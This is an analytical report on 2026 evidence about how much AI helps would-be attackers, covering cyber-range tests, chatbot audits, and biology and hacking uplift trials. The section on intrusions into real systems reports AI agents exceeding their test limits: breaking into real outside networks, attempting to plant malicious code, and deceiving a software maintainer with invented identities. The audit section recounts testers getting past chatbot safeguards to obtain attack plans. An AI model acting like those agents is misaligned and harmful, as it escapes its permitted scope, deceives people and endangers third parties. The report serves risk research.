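An unrelated fault prevented a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes suggest that its true rate is higher. The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

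The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 notes that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The Last Ones is easier still. Unlike a real intruder, who has to get in first and stay unnoticed, an agent starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. It also follows a path that the designers put there.

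AISI also measures progress with a large set of smaller tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies a nearly sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

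How far they exceeded them is unclear because there were too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can calculate a figure for such models only by limiting how much text they may process on each task, so the figure understates what they could do with a higher limit.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic said. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument against treating Anthropic's model as unique, but it also means that two companies had reached that level of ability. The December results went well beyond that level, but they don't show how the same agents would fare against a well-defended company.

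These tests bear more directly on the main claim than examinations do, because if an agent completes all the technical steps, its user doesn't have to learn them. A novice would still have to get the agent without its safeguards, choose a victim, profit from the break-in and avoid arrest. In the tests, the agents and their tools were also set up by AISI's staff, who are not novices.

### Intrusions into real systems

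In 2026 several models under test acted outside the simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that its security team discovered on 28 July. AISI had run an exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

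In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete the exercise, and in some runs a faulty instruction had led them to believe that they couldn't do so within its limits. (Others behaved the same way with correct instructions.)

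AISI's agents attempted attacks that failed, but other models succeeded. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered companies' systems during tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a model found previously unknown weaknesses, left its test environment and entered an outside company's working network. Booz Allen concludes that autonomous attack has arrived, but it sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in that conclusion.

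The intrusions are a partial answer to the objection that simulated networks are too easy, because these systems were real, their owners had every reason to protect them, and no skilled person was directing the attack step by step. They are weaker evidence of how often a criminal would succeed against a particular victim, because an agent free to look anywhere may find the weakest system within reach. The testing conditions were also unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that companies use to prevent misuse. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, and it is unsure how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

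The incidents are odd evidence about the link between intention and act, since the people running the tests intended no harm. They show that an agent can supply technical ability, and in AISI's case some of the deception, without its user asking for either. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned behaviour from very low to low, and attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

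### Testers posing as ordinary users

Audits test AI systems with their safeguards on to find out what help a user could get. In 2026, three organisations published large or prominent audits of whether AI systems would help with violence, and all three obtained a good deal of help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test ten popular chatbots. Researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried the chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

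Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* reports that, across all ten, about 75% of responses offered actionable help and about 12% discouraged violence. The products differed greatly. ASIS, an association of security professionals, gives assistance rates of 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI, while Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its responses. Companies made some quick fixes after the findings came out, so the percentages describe the products before those changes.

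The audit also counted discouragement, which was useful because a chatbot that only refuses withholds help with the plan, whereas one that tries to talk a boy out of it may also affect his resolve. The audit can't show whether discouragement has this effect, because it didn't involve real boys who might have changed their minds.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran a broader and more standardised test. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts, each a single question in English with no follow-up. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began by refusing but then supplied the material. Graders found that around a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help that a web search would not easily find.

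A refusal rate doesn't show how much help the other responses gave. About 43% of responses were not full refusals, but only about 33% gave usable help, so roughly one response in ten neither refused outright nor added much. The average also includes two models with their safety training removed. If every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused fully about 61% of the time.

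The models refused about 80% of prompts on explosives but only about a third of those on some other weapons. They complied with 17% of requests when the tester gave one purpose and 42% when the tester gave another, although the technical content was identical. A model can't verify a stranger's purpose, so a safeguard that depends heavily on it will stop candid attackers more reliably than dishonest ones. Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum because it asked each question only once and tested 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on its list. That is reasonable for a persistent user, who can ask again, but a different choice of questions could raise or lower the overall percentage.

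In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested what a persistent user might get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Their requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions. The investigators got past these with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from every platform in under 12 hours.

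ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment once on each platform and did not reveal which one produced which plan. The result therefore can't rank the four platforms or show how often such an attempt would succeed. The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of security and have improved their safeguards since the spring. Even so, GAO got a plan from Claude, which did best in CCDH's audit and was one of the two safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's, so a good average refusal rate doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

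### From an answer to an act

A chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions has failed to refuse, but its answer may be useless to an attacker, delay him or lead him into a mistake. GAO did the most to address this, checking the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Tech Against Terrorism treats a confident wrong answer as no help and considered technical accuracy when it graded answers on weapons. CCDH's percentages measure how often chatbots offered help, not how often that help was correct.

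The audits also differ in how they handle the baseline. *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism's longer account of its benchmark, describes comparing the models' answers directly with web search results. An automated system ran searches equivalent to each prompt and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graders assessed the difference. On weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that exceeded what was publicly available. A single such answer was enough for a model to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of what a typical user would get. The method also depends on the automated system searching as well as a determined person would, because a weak search would make every chatbot look more dangerous.

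GAO says the information it obtained "wasn't new" and that the danger is speed, because the platforms assembled it within hours when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is plausible, and saving time matters if Righetti is right that most would-be attackers soon give up. However, GAO did not have a second team try the same tasks with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. Its investigators were also professionals who knew how to test a system, and a novice might have stopped when the first account was suspended.

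Nobody in any of the three audits tried to act on an answer. The audits also can't show how many attackers would have lacked the knowledge without AI, and the value of an answer depends heavily on that. *Guardrails Under Test* objects that this reasoning focuses on a single decisive disclosure, while small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. That may well be true, but a benchmark of single questions can't measure this cumulative effect.

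### Refusals and models that nobody can recall

Safeguards can also block legitimate work, because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a medical researcher. This helps explain why companies don't simply refuse more. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The company also tries to distinguish between users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

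An arrangement like this requires the company to keep control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up that control, and users can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse. The two models in Tech Against Terrorism's test that had been stripped of this training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as the safest in its original form, so being open-weight did not by itself make a model unsafe. But that result holds only for the unmodified Falcon3, and its users are free to modify it.

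*Guardrails Under Test* responds to Glazzard and colleagues, who argued that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, familiar and easy to use. It accepts nearly all of their reasoning but replies that a model with its safeguards removed fits that description when it runs on a private computer, where no company monitors its use. The reply is more persuasive about the availability of such models than about their capability. Removing safeguards can damage a model's performance, and a compliance rate of 100% does not mean that the answers were right. The largest open-weight models also need far more computing power than an individual has at home, though somebody could offer a version without safeguards as an online service.

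How much an open-weight model could do depends on how far it trails the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI warns against applying its estimate of the gap to other fields, such as biology.

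Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook GLM-5.2 the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before Moonshot published the files. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, even when no one had tampered with them.

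Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its files in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three of the institute's newer ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. If open-weight models continue to trail by 4 to 7 months, one that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027, and its maker could not switch it off.

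## Trials of people working at a computer with AI

A chatbot's answer is useful only to someone who can judge it, follow it and fit it into the rest of the job. Researchers measure how well people do this in trials where participants write attack plans, answer technical questions or break into practice computer systems, some with AI and some with only the internet. The first trials found little difference between the groups. Later models helped a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

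### The first planning studies

In 2023, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 experts, students and novices write plans for biological attacks. Some used only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) reports that plans written with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had major flaws that made success extremely unlikely. Participants used the public versions of the chatbots, which often refused requests, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

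OpenAI avoided at least part of that problem by using a research version of its GPT-4 model with weaker safeguards. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Graders marked the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, but OpenAI could not rule out chance as the explanation.

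With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial was unlikely to detect a gain of this size. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, an assumed but plausible figure, a true gain of 0.88 points would reach statistical significance in only about one such trial in three. The result was therefore compatible with AI giving no help or a modest but useful amount.

AI can also make people's work worse. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological risk that was new to them. Those who consulted a model did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because they believed things the model had made up, but this difference was not significant either.

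### Anthropic's trials with stronger models

In March 2025, Anthropic reported a mild benefit for novices, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have ruined it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The benefit was clearer with Anthropic's next models, Claude 4, whose users scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

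Anthropic presents this result as an update to the 2023 finding of no difference and attributes it to better models. Better models probably explain much of the change, but RAND's participants had struggled with refusals and Anthropic's faced none, so part of the improvement may come from removing the safeguards. The groups were also small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives their size as eight to ten people and names the consultancy Deloitte as the grader. Of the seven AI companies assessed that July, it lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

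Anthropic then gave a harder task to biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus from synthetic DNA. In the first trial, in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

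| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group of six. The size of the gain is less clear because accounts of Anthropic's chart differ. Some give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a gain of about 1.7-fold. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, gives the control group's score as 0.27, which would make the gain about 2.4-fold. The chart includes control groups from two different trials, which may explain the discrepancy.

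Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and so did the best one written with Opus 4.6. A protocol with two critical failures is no more likely to work as written than one with ten, so average scores can improve a lot before anybody succeeds. Suppose that errors occurred independently and at the average rate. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 would then make a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, but the chance would still be below 1%. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and at that level the chance would be about 15%. (Real errors cluster in the work of weaker participants, so the true chances of a flawless protocol are probably somewhat higher.)

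The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, but they also had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the earlier group had four. The result therefore does not establish that the newer model was less helpful. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists using the same model, so the biologists' own contribution doesn't seem to have improved the result much.

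In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help. They also noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. This could waste months of a would-be attacker's time.

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic tested five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI, because a serious group would not consist only of biologists. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help at most stages and helped least with acquiring and producing an agent, but every plan had critical gaps. In a similar trial on new chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with AI did significantly better and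 produced plans that looked plausible on paper but had practical obstacles the model could not resolve. The control group of three is too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

### An exercise in defence

Anthropic's strongest sign that AI can replace scarce specialists comes from a harmless task. Each pair, a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

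Anthropic ran the exercise again for Mythos 5.1 in September, with five pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. A reversal would be unsurprising if the two kinds of biologist were about equally good with AI and chance decided the order. But every pair had AI, so neither exercise measured how much AI helps beyond what the internet already provides, and the estimate of days saved is only the graders' opinion. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model.

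The specialists kept one advantage that matters for misuse. They noticed technical problems the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. In its tests of Mythos 5.1 on attack planning, Anthropic likewise found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their later work. These findings support the view that trained people will benefit sooner than novices.

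MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic relies mostly on these judgements by small panels for its conclusion about new kinds of weapon.

### Novices answering biology questions

The largest gain for novices comes from a study that asked separate questions, so no larger plan depended on each answer being right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve good or bad ends.) Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which evaluates AI systems, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

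Zhang and colleagues called people novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of the participants, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The time limit ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

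People with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude, and could check one against another. The others had to search the web with AI summaries switched off. The researchers logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most people answering the written questions worked in person for an hourly wage and gained nothing by cheating.

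Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% with AI, a ratio of 3.4. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it appears to be an odds ratio, as its interval is. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5% means odds of about 1 to 19 and 17% means about 1 to 5. The improvement is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got about five questions in six wrong.

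The average hides wide differences between tasks:

| Task set | Average score, internet only | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, was the only one of the eight on which AI did not help. Both groups received the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the AI's advantage, because participants still had to understand the source but no longer had to find it. If so, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding sources, which a determined person might do more slowly in a library. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions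 and some models refused to help with the task.

### Better than experts, worse than the models

Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI scored higher on three. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the questions about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

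The comparison favored the novices, who had AI and up to an hour and a half for each question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes and worked without AI. An expert with the same tools and time as the novices would presumably have done better than either group. The result supports a narrower but still important conclusion, that a novice with AI and ample time can now match a specialist who has much less time and no AI on a written question.

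The models often scored higher alone than the novices who could consult them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, and on a set of general laboratory questions it scored 60.5% to their 42.2%. Some of this gap exists because the best model was chosen in hindsight, while participants had several models and couldn't know which was right. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and 83% tried to verify the models' answers.

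In these tests, people who deferred more to the AI scored better. A real attacker would find it hard to follow this as a rule, because a mistake that loses a test-taker one mark could end a real project. Participants also judged their own success poorly. Those with AI who said they were 100% certain averaged about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for equally certain people without it. AI made people's confidence a slightly better indicator of whether they were right, but it also made them more confident.

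Novices with AI beat the best model on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation between a person and a model helps on open-ended problems. They may be right, but the set had only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online.

The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI, objects that nearly all the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal. This is a good objection, since people who don't meet a barrier won't complain about it. The measurement is also flawed. An AI program labelled participants' written comments, and it recorded refusals by an AI for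 25% of people when they had AI and for 22% when they had none to refuse them, so the labels are poor evidence about safeguards.

### A trial of computer break-ins

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar comparison for computer crime, and the results were much less dramatic. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, and gave half of them AI chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

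Each participant attempted "attack chains", series of linked challenges that make up a complete break-in. The chains covered moving through a network, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting a software weakness. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of AI's effect were generally not statistically significant.

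An 18-point increase would matter if it were real, but this trial was too small to show whether it is. Dividing 157 people by access to AI and then by skill leaves perhaps 40 in each group. If 20% of novices completed the chain without AI and 38% with it (hypothetical rates chosen to match the 18-point difference), the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way. The true effect could then be zero or twice as large as the one measured. The finding that novices gained more than technical participants is uncertain for the same reason.

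AI also seemed to save time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though again without statistical significance. These figures include only people who finished, so if AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the figures understate the time it saved everyone else.

### Onboarding and execution

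Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gets people started by giving them some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. They distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every step.

The difference matters a lot in a long task. In a hypothetical task with five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, 7.8% of people finish. If AI helps only with onboarding, raising the first step to 90%, many more people get started but only 11.7% finish. If it raises all five steps to 90%, 59% finish.

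The trial may have understated execution uplift. AI presumably gets some people through the first question who would have failed it unaided, and they are likely to be weaker than people who passed on their own. The AI group therefore contains more weak participants from the second question onwards, so an equal success rate would mean that AI was still helping. Researchers would have to start people at random points along the chain to separate this selection effect cleanly from AI's help on later questions.

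Onboarding still matters for crime. Many would-be offenders give up early, as Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism suggest, and an early success may keep some of them trying. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and want AI developers to focus on not enabling new ones. The participants also had only about eight hours and no choice of system, whereas an attacker can choose an easy target or come back the next day.

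Refusals slowed participants somewhat. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues don't report how many would have finished without the safeguards. A refusal on the first question could do more than delay a novice if it discourages them from starting.

### Why the two fields gave different answers

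The biology and computer trials used models of roughly the same generation, so differences between the models explain little of the gap in results. Differences in how the researchers defined success explain much more. Zhang and colleagues scored most answers one at a time, while an attack chain requires every step to work. If a chain consisted of five questions, each as hard as the average biology question, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 17% would raise the chance of getting all five right about 450-fold, from about 1 in 3.2 million to about 1 in 7,000. A trial with 157 people would almost certainly still record no success in either group.

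The participants also had to do different things. A novice can complete a multiple-choice test by copying the chatbot's answers, and about 80% of those with AI asked for direct answers to key questions. Someone breaking into a practice network has to enter commands, notice what went wrong, describe it to the chatbot and understand the reply. A novice may not know which part of an error message matters, and so may describe the problem poorly.

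Amazon's experiment on weapons plans fits this explanation, since its participants received good explanations of chemistry but did not write significantly better chemical plans. Anthropic's trials also fit, since average scores rose but every protocol still contained at least one fatal error. The difference in results therefore depends more on whether a trial tested parts of a task or the whole task than on whether it involved biology or computing.

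Differences in the number of people and outcomes widened the gap further. Zhang and colleagues planned for nearly 400 answers from ten people to their multiple-choice and short-answer questions, enough to measure the effect on those questions fairly precisely. Aguirre and colleagues had many more people but far fewer outcomes per person. The biology result is stronger evidence about the tasks, while the computer result may be better evidence about how people vary. Neither is good evidence about criminals, who differ from paid participants in motive, patience and willingness to take risks.

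### How far the 2025 results still apply

RAND's researchers superseded their own computer crime trial within a month of publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer as an agent. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Nearly all the human participants had failed some of these same challenges with chatbots and eight hours to work.

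The agent did the work that had held novices back. It entered the commands and read the errors, so nobody had to relay information between the computer and the chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the test, which included no novices. A real beginner might misread the agent's progress or stop at the installation, though a chatbot can help with that too. At least once, a model built on progress another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The practice systems also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include. Even so, it would be a mistake to cite the 2025 trial as evidence that AI barely helps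 novices with computer attacks.

A trial that gives everyone the same few hours with a chatbot also doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by spending more money. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents got steadily further as they received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can't improve his own skill may be able to pay for more attempts by the agent.

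The gain on questions measured in the 2025 biology trials is probably too low for late 2026, because models have become much better at the questions. Mythos 5.1 alone scores about 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice what Zhang and colleagues' novices scored with the models of 2025, so a novice who copied its answers would now do better than they did. Safeguards have also changed. Most participants in 2025 met little resistance, but Anthropic's public models now block much of virology, and the company's strongest planning results come from versions that the public cannot use.

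Whole biological plans have improved more slowly. Through June 2026, every plan produced in Anthropic's trials had a critical gap, even those by people with doctorates. Someone with a flawless plan would still have to do the laboratory work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that AI gave novices only a modest benefit in that work.

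## Trials of beginners working in a laboratory with AI

Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let half of them use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reported that four people with AI and five without completed the main tasks. Some people took this as confirmation that chatbots can't teach laboratory skills, and others as a sign that the chatbots of 2025 were too weak. Later work on the participants' notebooks suggests that on at least one task, many of them failed before manual skill mattered.

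### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. Three "core" tasks represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

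Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocol. They had to find a method, pick the right items from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

Active Site accepted people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they were closer to biology students than to the general public.

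The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous topics. For the other group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally for the study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so a difference between the groups can't be due to the training.

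Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a level their own staff could reach with the materials supplied, but they did this before learning who had used AI. These precautions matter because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in the result.

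### What the participants achieved

The table combines the paper's main result with the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
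| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, though some summaries of the trial wrongly say that nobody did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or increasing it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

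A few capable people determined this result. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who managed both cloning and virus production had completed the core. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group would have managed both (18% × 12%), but 6.6% did, because people who were good at one tended to be good at the other. Active Site notes that when so few capable people are randomly assigned to two groups, one or two of them can swing the result.

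The clearest sign that AI helped came from cell culture, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55.3%). The P value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Excluding dropouts can distort a comparison, but 64 people in each group met the attendance rule, so AI doesn't seem to have affected who stayed.

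However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not require stronger evidence to account for this. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, at least one of the four would have a P value of 0.059 or lower about a fifth of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation because people with AI also completed the cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

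### Why the trial would usually miss a doubling

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, a chance known as the trial's power. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and power falls sharply when successes are rare.

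Suppose AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. On average, five people would then succeed without AI and ten with it. Chance would typically make that gap three or four people wider or narrower. With numbers this small, the test the researchers used requires a large difference. Ten successes against five would give a P value of 0.14, which is not significant. If five people succeeded without AI, at least 13 would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant.

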